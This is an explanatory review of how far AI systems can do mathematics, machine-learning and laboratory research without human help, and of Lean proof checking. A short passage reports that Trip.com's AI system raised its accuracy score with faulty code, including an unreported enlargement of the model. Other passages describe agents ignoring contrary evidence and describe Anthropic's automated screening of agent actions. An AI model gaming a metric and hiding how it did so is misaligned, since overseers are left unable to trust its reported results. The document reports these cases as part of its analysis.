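The cycle double cover claim is easier to test. Someone could run the published prompt 20 times on the original GPT-5.6 Sol with no internet access. A high success rate would show that the model can prove the conjecture with no help beyond the prompt, even if OpenAI's staff stepped in during the original run. For the ten proofs, outsiders could write their own prompts and run them on the public GPT-6 Astra. But its training data may include the solutions, and a success would not show what OpenAI's staff had told the internal version.

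## Does human guidance still improve the work?

Human guidance still seems to improve AI research, although few studies have measured its effect and none has cleanly isolated that effect. In the most detailed experiment, guidance at six points raised the share of acceptable papers from 25% to 87.5%. But the guidance came from a script, and at least some of the scores came from the system's own quality check. In mathematics, people have turned an AI system's sketch into a full proof and a minor AI result into a publishable one.

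### Seven levels of guidance

AutoResearchClaw is a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how much human input the system needs. They chose ten machine-learning topics, such as how to choose between models when data are scarce, and ran each topic in seven modes. Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or above counted as acceptable.

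| Mode | Where the guidance came | Interventions | Valid papers out of 10 | Mean quality | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 (25%) |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 (50%) |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 (37.5%) |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 (50%) |
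| CoPilot | All six points of the Pre- and Post-Experiment modes | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Thorough | The boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage, mostly as approvals | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 (50%) |

The percentages leave out runs that produced no valid paper. Out of all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers and Full-Auto two.

The timing of the guidance seems to have mattered more than the amount. Guidance before the experiment kept the plans realistic. On one topic, it cut the number of combinations to test from 240 to 60. But the finished papers still tended to claim too much. Guidance after the experiment kept the claims in line with the measurements but could not supply missing results.

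The topic on scarce data shows how an automatic run can fail without crashing. In Full-Auto mode, the system compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will do on new data. It reported exactly zero bias for all eight, so readers could not use its paper to choose among them. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed the system's check for invented numbers. In CoPilot mode, the system had guidance to make sure the methods gave different results, and they did. The Full-Auto paper scored 4, and the CoPilot paper scored 8.

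Those two scores came from the system's own final quality check, which is also one of the six points where CoPilot receives guidance. Liu and colleagues ran another test, on 25 topics, with separate graders. Two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis of the results, and human experts graded a subset. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, so guidance improved the score by 9%. About four fifths of the gain came from better analysis. The benefit looks much smaller in this test, but it covered experiments rather than finished papers, so the gains need not match.

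It is also odd that CoPilot scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step on the topics Liu and colleagues could compare. They say every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, and Step-by-Step covered every stage, so it should have had everything CoPilot had, plus many approvals. They think unnecessary approvals add noise. Some of the gap may be luck, because each mode had only one run per topic.

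Luck clearly affects this system's results. When Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best paper, the mean score was 5.62 instead of 4.03. They warn against comparing these figures directly with those from single runs. Still, only three of the ten selected papers were acceptable, compared with seven from single CoPilot runs, so extra attempts probably can't replace human guidance.

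### A conference for AI authors

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a "controlled study" in which the best scientific work came from collaboration between people and AI. The cited source, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), is the organisers' report on an October 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers, not a controlled study.

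The conference received 253 complete papers. Three language models scored all of them, human experts read the top 79, and the organisers accepted 48. The human co-authors estimated how much of the work AI had done at four stages: the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers.

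If autonomy had made no difference, about 11 of the 48 accepted papers would have been fully AI-driven. The actual number was about seven, a difference that could easily be chance. AI did more than half of the work at every stage in similar shares of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). At most, these results suggest that a small human contribution helps.

The human contribution may also have been care rather than scientific insight. An automatic check by Bianchi and colleagues flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions. Any attentive co-author could have removed these references, and people who leave everything to a machine may be less attentive.

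### Ticket retrieval and search ranking

Two companies have compared AI agents' results with those of their own staff on the same system. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs had agents improve a search tool for telecom faults. Given an engineer's fault report, the tool searches more than half a million documents for ones about the same incident. The agents' best tool put a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 38.0% for the best human-built tool. The gap was wider for the top ten results, which included a correct document for 63.0% of queries with the agents' tool and 78.3% with the human-built one.

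The project took ten weeks, while the human-built tool had taken about ten months. But the agents started with the data, code, evaluation method and earlier results that people had prepared. Min and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison.

The human-built tool combines several models, reorders the results in a second pass and uses extra AI-generated training data. In some runs, the researchers described these techniques in the agents' instructions, but no agent tried any of them. The agents mostly adjusted settings, such as training for two rounds instead of one. Written advice evidently helps little unless someone makes sure the system acts on it. People also had to step in when agents stopped early or repeated experiments.

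*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a similar project at the travel company Trip.com, on the model that ranks accommodation in search results. Over about a month, people improved the model's accuracy by 0.118 points on a 100-point scale. An AI system then added another 0.083 points in about a week, using roughly 1,650 hours of GPU time, compared with about 150 for the human step.

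This result is evidence of the AI system's speed, but we can learn little from it about the value of guidance. A scientist set the goals, settled disagreements between the three language models and sometimes redirected the work, so the second step was guided too. Wu and Hsieh also didn't test a team of people working alone with the same computing power, and they ran each version only once.

### Two joint papers in mathematics

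In the paper on independent sets, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Lower bounds for multivariate independence polynomials and their generalisations*, used AI differently for each of their two main results. The first concerns a network in which every point has a weight. Each independent set contributes the product of its points' weights, and the theorem gives a lower bound for the total. If point *v* has weight *λᵥ* and *dᵥ* neighbours, the bound is the product, over all points, of

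(1 + (*dᵥ* + 1)*λᵥ*)^(1/(*dᵥ* + 1))

For example, a chain of three points with weight 1 has five independent sets: the empty set, the three single points, and the two ends together. The bound is about 4.76.

Other mathematicians had already proved the case where all the weights are equal. The general proof removes one point at a time, which reduces the problem to a single inequality between ordinary numbers. Lee and Seo largely left that inequality to AI models. Several models proved it, and Lee and Seo combined the solutions into a cleaner argument.

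The second result allows two kinds of particle and forbids only neighbours of the same kind. Lee and Seo describe Aletheia's answer as closer to an incomplete sketch than a proof, but it contained the main ideas. Its approach was to study all the planes that lie above a certain curved surface. If two planes lie above the surface, so does the plane whose coefficients are the geometric means of theirs. One can therefore check each neighbour of a point separately and then combine the results.

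When Lee and Seo filled in the details, they kept Aletheia's statements of two important steps but wrote their own proofs of them. Feng and colleagues report that other models received the same prompt, but Lee and Seo found only Aletheia's answer useful. In this case the collaboration did better than the AI alone, which had not produced a complete proof.

People set the direction in the other joint paper, which generalises Erdős problem 1051. The problem is whether the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … grow very fast. Aletheia solved the original problem. The mathematicians then proved a version with longer products of consecutive terms and asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed raising each term to its own power and gave a rough argument. The mathematicians weakened one of the assumptions,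 wrote a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the result is the best possible.

Feng and colleagues rate the generalisation as publishable, unlike Aletheia's original solution, so by their ratings the collaboration produced the more significant result. But this compares two different theorems, and we can't tell from it what the models would have found if someone had simply told them to keep generalising.

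### Where guidance helps and where it costs time

Guidance is most valuable when a little of it prevents a lot of wasted work. The clearest case is an ambiguous question, such as the Erdős problems that Aletheia misread. Aletheia also misread First Proof's fifth question in one of its two runs. Clarifying a question takes almost no effort, but it would not have turned all of those answers into real solutions, because the intended question is often much harder.

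People also help by judging whether a result is meaningful. Someone who knew the subject would have noticed that eight identical zeros can't show which method is best. At Trip.com, the AI system sometimes improved the accuracy score with faulty code, for instance by making the model larger without reporting it. A person had to read the code to find this because it wasn't visible from the score alone.

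The choice of question matters too. Problem 1051 led to a publishable paper because mathematicians decided to generalise it and knew which assumptions were worth weakening.

Approving every step is a poor use of people's time. If a system waited an average of two hours for each approval, the 23 interventions in Step-by-Step mode would add 46 hours to a run, while CoPilot's six would add 12. In AutoResearchClaw's results, Step-by-Step also produced worse papers on average than CoPilot.

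People guiding the work can also drop a good idea too early. The first two designs from Trip.com's AI system were less accurate than the human-designed model, and a busy team might have stopped there. The system instead tested whether the second design was learning too fast. Slowing that design's training more than doubled its gain over the original model, from 0.068 to 0.159 points, which put it ahead of the human design.

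### Other explanations for the benefit

A guided run uses a person's time as well as computing time, so a fair comparison would give the unguided system extra attempts that cost as much as the person's time. AutoResearchClaw's best-of-three runs come close to this, and they suggest that the extra effort explains only part of the benefit of guidance.

Lee and Seo specialize in the field of their theorem, and few users could have completed Aletheia's sketch. AutoResearchClaw's script included specific advice about each experiment, which would have been unusually well targeted if its writers had already seen automatic runs fail. Someone who did not know the subject might have added nothing or made the work worse.

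Graders may prefer papers that people have edited, even if the science is no better. AI graders have their own biases. At the Agents4Science conference, Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the favourable results. In AutoResearchClaw, people guided the system to keep its claims within the recorded results, which the graders of the experiments also reward. That is good scientific practice, but it means people were partly coaching the system for the test.

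Both joint papers in mathematics used models from around November 2025. The Trip.com team used GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the main AutoResearchClaw comparison used GPT-5.3-codex. AI systems have since written many complete proofs without help, so people probably contribute much less now by filling in the details of a proof sketch. The studies can't show whether people's advantage in choosing questions has also shrunk.

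A better experiment would randomly assign the same problems to guided and unguided runs of one current model, give each run the same budget, and not tell the graders which runs were guided. It would also use live guides with different levels of expertise. None of these studies did all of this.

### Will the human advantage last?

Chess is the usual example of a human advantage that faded. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person working with a computer, a team known as a "centaur", could still beat a computer alone. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little in ordinary play, and a player who overrules the program usually picks a worse move.

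Wu and Hsieh think that taste in research, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, still gives people an advantage. But they suggest that AI systems may eventually acquire it too, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Even if that never happens, Wu and Hsieh expect people to spend most of their time on the small part of the work that sets its direction.

The opposing view is that human guidance still helps with the parts of research that nobody has automated. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of developments up to June 2026, concludes that AI is reliable on structured tasks with checkable answers but weak at judging novelty and scientific value, and that people should therefore stay in charge. Bisht and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't fix this in the natural sciences, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and much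 of a laboratory's practical knowledge, so models can't learn either from them. They exempt mathematics, where a proof assistant can find an error within seconds.

Bisht and colleagues also tested how varied AI systems' ideas are. They gave 12 leading models published papers in biology and materials science and asked for new hypotheses. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, by a standard measure of diversity, while ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to 3.6. This is a good reason not to treat several AI systems as independent advisers. But the experiment compared the models only with one another, so it does not show that ten scientists would have had more varied ideas.

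The chess comparison fits the search for proofs better than the rest of research. Chess and proof search both have a clear test of success, so a system can practise and improve without anyone judging its work. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents found a proof within days, although Buckmaster and Alpöge's guided work later produced the stronger result. Researchers also have to choose their questions, which chess players do not, and may wait years to learn whether they chose well. This slow feedback will probably help humans keep their advantage in choosing questions for longer, but that advantage may not be permanent.

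## Can AI systems do machine-learning and laboratory research alone?

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can carry out a significant project in either field alone, from choosing the question to establishing the answer. In machine learning, systems can run experiments and write papers without help, but people still decide what to study and which results to believe. In laboratory science, people usually do the physical work as well. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but did none of it fully autonomously.

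### Why success is harder to judge

Lean can accept or reject a proof within seconds. Bisht and colleagues contrast this with the search for new materials, where a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the measurements.

The main example is the solid electrolyte, the part of a solid-state battery that carries ions between the electrodes. It has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. A material with twice the usual conductivity would be of little use if it fell apart after 50 charges. Conductivity measurements can also be misleading, because part of the measured resistance may come from the boundaries between the material's grains or from its contact with the electrodes.

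The number of predictions an AI system makes is a poor measure of its discoveries. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had already made 736 of them by the time of publication. That is about 0.03%, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Bisht and colleagues cite a review in which two materials scientists asked whether the proposed structures were new, possible to make and useful, and found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests.

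Machine learning falls between mathematics and laboratory research. An experiment takes computing time rather than months of bench work, and it produces a numerical result. But the result is meaningful only if the experiment is sound, and AutoResearchClaw's eight identical zeros came from a flawed experiment. Small improvements are also hard to interpret. A rise in accuracy from 80.0% to 80.3% may reflect a slightly better method, luck, or more tuning than the old method received.

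### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in 2024. The system proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, draws the figures, drafts a paper and simulates peer review. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) puts the cost at under $15 per paper. It also cites a report by the team behind a rival system, Agent Laboratory, that a substantial share of The AI Scientist's experiments failed because of coding errors.

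The second version searches a tree of experiments, extending the promising branches and dropping the rest. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana entered three of the system's papers in a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

Sakana says the system wrote the papers without human edits, but its staff gave the system the workshop's broad topic, read its output and submitted the three papers they thought best. One success in three submissions therefore doesn't measure how often the system succeeds. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

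### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. Its Gemini agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament, and scientists decide which to test.

The best-known test came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles, reach so many different species. They found that these pieces of DNA pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The team had not published this finding when they gave the co-scientist the question. Within two days, it produced the correct explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis.

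New Scientist later reported that the team had given the system their own 2023 paper, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The missing step was that the DNA can also use tails from viruses outside its own host cell. Penadés told the magazine that every part of the answer had already been published and the system had put the parts together.

That ability is useful and may save a laboratory years of work on the wrong idea. But the prompt already contained most of the idea, and the people who asked had the experiments that showed which hypothesis was correct. The episode is good evidence that the system can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, but it doesn't show that the system could have made the discovery alone.

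### What end-to-end systems can do in 2026

Later systems produce papers much faster. Kong and colleagues describe FARS, which wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, using about 114 million tokens for each. Another system, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims that the results did not support, and revised its draft until the review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. Neither the speed nor the score shows how many papers contain a correct and useful finding. Kong and colleagues conclude that, as of June 2026, end-to-end systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences.

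AI systems have improved most clearly at reproducing existing research. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and that the best had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. Reproducing a result requires much less judgement than original research, since somebody has already designed the experiment and the right answer is known.

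In chemistry and biology, the best-known systems date from 2023 to 2025. ChemCrow connects a language model to 18 chemistry tools. It planned and carried out several syntheses, including that of a new coloured compound. Coscientist used GPT-4 to design and run a well-known type of reaction that uses palladium to join carbon atoms. Feng and Liu describe the human role in both as minimal, but that refers to running the experiments. People built the laboratory equipment and set the tasks.

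Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It chose the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. Kosmos, a related system, reads papers and analyses a dataset that a scientist supplies. Its developers reported that independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. That rate is good for suggestions but poor for a long argument, because if a conclusion depended on ten such statements and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 10% of the time.

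| System | Field | What it does | Reported result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Machine learning | Goes from idea to finished paper | One of three workshop submissions passed review | Gave the topic, chose the submissions |
| Agent Laboratory | Machine learning | Carries out and writes up an idea | 84% lower cost | Supplied the idea |
| FARS | Automated research | Runs projects continuously | 100 papers in 228 hours | Unclear |
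| ChemCrow | Chemistry | Plans and runs syntheses | A new coloured compound, among others | Set the tasks |
| Coscientist | Chemistry | Designs and runs reactions | Successful palladium reactions | Set the tasks |
| Robin | Biology | Proposes experiments, analyses data | A drug candidate for an eye disease | Chose the disease, did the bench work |
| Kosmos | Several sciences | Reads papers, analyses data | 79.4% of statements accurate | Supplied the goal and data |

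Most of these results are outputs or single successes, so they can't be used to calculate the share of attempts that led to a real finding. The larger studies in mathematics provide that figure.

### A formula for gluons

Theoretical physics has produced a clearer success. *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely gluons are to interact in a particular way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called negative and positive helicity. A textbook argument implies that the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

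Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger disagreed with the textbook argument. It assumes that the gluons' momenta have no special alignment, and it fails for one kind of alignment. The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expressions were extremely complicated and became much more so with each added gluon, so they wanted a simple formula for any number. They had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, but Strominger recalls that it "just fumbled".

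Strominger brought the problem to OpenAI in January at the invitation of Alex Lupsasca, a former student who works there. According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger deliberately chose a problem that had resisted a team's efforts but that they understood well enough to state clearly. The work then took four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions that people had calculated by hand.
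2. It noticed a pattern in the simpler versions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours and proved the formula.
4. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. The formula also satisfied a standard recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

The two accounts differ slightly on the third step. OpenAI says the internal model came up with the same formula itself, while Harvard says only that the model proved the answer GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed. The prompt would show whether the internal model was given the formula, which would have made its task easier.

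This result would probably be a C, or collaboration, on Google DeepMind's scale. The physicists suspected that the textbook conclusion was wrong and worked out the cases in which the model found its pattern. The models then found and proved a formula that the physicists had been unable to find. Lupsasca calls the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "that is done by an AI", which gives the physicists too little credit. In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) described a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity, which researchers again found with the help of GPT-5.2 Pro.

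The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed has long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas, and he considers this case especially well suited to AI. The case is much closer to mathematics than to laboratory science, because the physicists could check the formula without running an experiment.

### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

AI companies probably do the most AI-assisted research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

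"Led" is a level on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it. Leading is therefore more than helping but less than working alone. (Soni gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference to the trend.)

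Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models, which might rate Claude generously or miss decisions that researchers made in unrecorded conversations. The share also depends on how work is counted. If a person spends a morning deciding which experiment to run and agents then complete 40 tasks to run it, AI did nearly all the tasks, but the person may have made the most important decision. The steep rise is more convincing than the level, because a rater that always favoured Claude should have inflated the February figure too.

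People supervised the work but could not have watched all of it, because about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened each action before an agent could carry it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Screening on this scale has to be mostly automatic, and blocking forbidden actions does not measure the quality of the research.

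In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to deploy a model. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

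METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has come closest to providing an outside check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

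That estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

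METR's findings suggest that a large speed-up does not require autonomy. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers inside the company see "signs of life".

An AI system doing research alone would need to be able to choose what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes the test as whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, but the score as how often it matched the researcher's judgement, which is a very different achievement. Either way, the test covers the next step within a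 project that somebody had already chosen.

### The argument that agents are not built for discovery

In May 2026, Bisht and colleagues argued that current AI agents are useful "co-scientists" but that larger models and better harnesses won't make them autonomous in the natural sciences. They discuss what published papers leave out, how similar different models' ideas are, and how agents choose problems and respond to evidence.

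They say AI draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. A system can search for a material with high conductivity once somebody asks for one, but it does not decide that conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.6%. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference in output, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it.

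In a study of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. A scientist who ignores contrary evidence can miss a discovery. Dan Shechtman's Nobel Prize-winning discovery of quasicrystals began in 1982, when he saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry thought to be impossible in crystals. Many scientists dismissed the pattern as an error, and an AI system that relied on the literature would probably have done the same.

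AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how well AI can solve a problem that somebody has already defined. Supporters of autonomous science cite it as an example, but Bisht and colleagues reply that people had stated the problem 50 years earlier and had a clear way to score the answers.

A better objection is that most of the obstacles look removable. To remove them, Bisht and colleagues recommend training on records of failed experiments, using scientific simulators to check answers, and giving agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly. Some evidence already suggests that failure records help. In 2016, a model trained partly on unpublished failed syntheses beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making certain new compounds. An automated laboratory would also generate its own failure records.

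The study of 25,000 runs also partly supports this objection. The choice of base model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the harness explained only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues use this result to argue that a better harness won't fix the problem, but it also suggests that a better model might. They would answer that more training of the current kind can't supply knowledge nobody has written down.

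Their argument therefore describes laboratory science in early 2026 convincingly, but it is much weaker as a forecast. It also applies less to machine learning, where a failed experiment takes hours rather than months and leaves a complete record on a computer.

### What carries over from mathematics

People help AI systems in almost the same ways across fields. Strominger chose a problem that was ready for a model, much as mathematicians had done for the eigenweights paper, and Sakana's staff picked the best papers from a larger pool. Earlier work can also reveal an answer in any field, but this may be harder to notice in biology, where the parts of a hypothesis can be spread over several papers, none of which states the conclusion.

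The strategy of trying thousands of problems works poorly in laboratory research. OpenAI could pose 4,000 mathematical problems because each attempt required few resources and Lean could check many of the answers. A laboratory that can work on ten materials at a time, and needs two months to make and test each one, would need about 67 years to test 4,000 candidates. Someone has to choose which few to make first, and that choice is a large part of the research. The strategy works better in machine learning, but only for questions that a small experiment can settle.

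Success in proving theorems is good evidence that AI systems can also succeed in theoretical physics and the more mathematical parts of machine learning, but much weaker evidence that they can succeed in chemistry or biology. A model that can find a proof in hours still has to wait for cells to grow in a biology experiment, and it may misread the result.

The record of a run is also less complete in a laboratory than in mathematics, where a full transcript contains nearly everything that people told the system. A laboratory technician may know that one supplier's reagent is unreliable and quietly use another. The experiment then works partly because of human expertise that the agent's log does not show. Video of the bench work would help, and Bisht and colleagues already recommend recording it for use as training data.

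Counting failures should be easier. Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which an AI system must enter each hypothesis before it runs a simulation or an automated experiment. Human scientists often resist registering hypotheses because they see it as extra paperwork, but software can do it automatically. If Sakana's system had registered every paper it started, readers would know how many attempts it took to produce the one that passed review.

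## Can machines take over the checking?

Machines can take over much of the checking. Lean can verify that a proof is valid without anyone reading it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim. AI reviewers catch many errors in ordinary written proofs but also accept many false proofs. Neither kind of check shows whether a result is new or who found it.

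### What a Lean check establishes

One wrong step can invalidate a long proof. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) considers an AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting 1,000 in a row right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Lean avoids this problem by checking every step down to the axioms. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. Most of the definitions a proof uses come from Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users build and review together.

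Machine checking has a few loopholes. An author can make a proof trivial by adding the theorem itself to the Lean file as an axiom. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind library of 7,559 formal statements. A proof counts as correct there only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and leaves no "sorry" placeholder. Separate programs, such as Comparator, guard against code that changes the meaning of the statement. Lean's kernel could contain a bug, but wrong formal statements are much more common.

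Eigner and colleagues describe a check as a chain of two steps, from the author's claim to a formal artefact and from that artefact to a verdict. Lean secures the second step, because if it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. It can't secure the first, in which a person or a model translates the claim into a formal statement, because it has no information about what the author meant.

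Their small worked example starts with the claim that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*) for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, at *x* = 1. An AI agent noticed that 0.37 could be exact or rounded and wrote a formal statement for each reading. Lean accepted a proof that the maximum is not exactly 37/100 and another that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375. Only the author of the claim can say which reading was intended. If the agent had tested just one without mentioning the other, a reader would have seen only "proved" or only "refuted".

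### How a formal statement can go wrong

Sometimes the error in a formal statement is a single word or letter. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI system that is asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports a real example in which a formal version of Erdős problem 480 required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

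A hidden default is harder to notice. Many Mathlib functions return a value even where mathematicians consider the result undefined. For example, Mathlib gives 0 as the least element of an empty set of natural numbers. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as a natural number. No such *n* exists, because every number equals itself plus 0, but Lean still sets *n* to 0. If the book then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), Lean accepts a proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, although *r* does not exist either. Bastounis and colleagues constructed this example to show that a definition can be meaningless even when Lean reports no error.

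The maintainers of the DeepMind library have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out an assumption, and about a third came from misunderstandings of Lean's conventions. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has coefficients for powers above its highest one. These all equal 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the requirement.

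Most of these errors probably don't make a problem easier. An audit of 100 of the library's benchmark statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, seven differed slightly from the original claim but were at least as hard, and three were weaker than the original.

Even careful experts make such mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalised the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand and reviewed each one. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then audited the results and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another seven papers, the audit showed that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gives a bound that contains the logarithm of a whole number but does not exclude 1, whose logarithm is 0.

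AI systems can help to find bad statements, but they also overlook some. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised part of the theory of machine learning, describes three false statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of checking. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. Repeated failure to prove a statement is therefore a good reason to reread it, as is a suspiciously easy proof.

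### The Navier–Stokes formalisation

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and described two mismatches. The first is a constant in a lemma. The written proof controls *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from, while the closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so the Lean estimate is weaker. The second is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version proves a different bound, which involves an extra quantity, by a different argument.

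Both mismatches are in intermediate steps and do not affect the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs referees like any other paper because Lean checked a somewhat different proof.

They attribute such mismatches to how AI systems write Lean proofs. A system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing rewards it for following the original argument. To show this, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0 rather than 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean's acceptance of it doesn't show that the original proof was correct.

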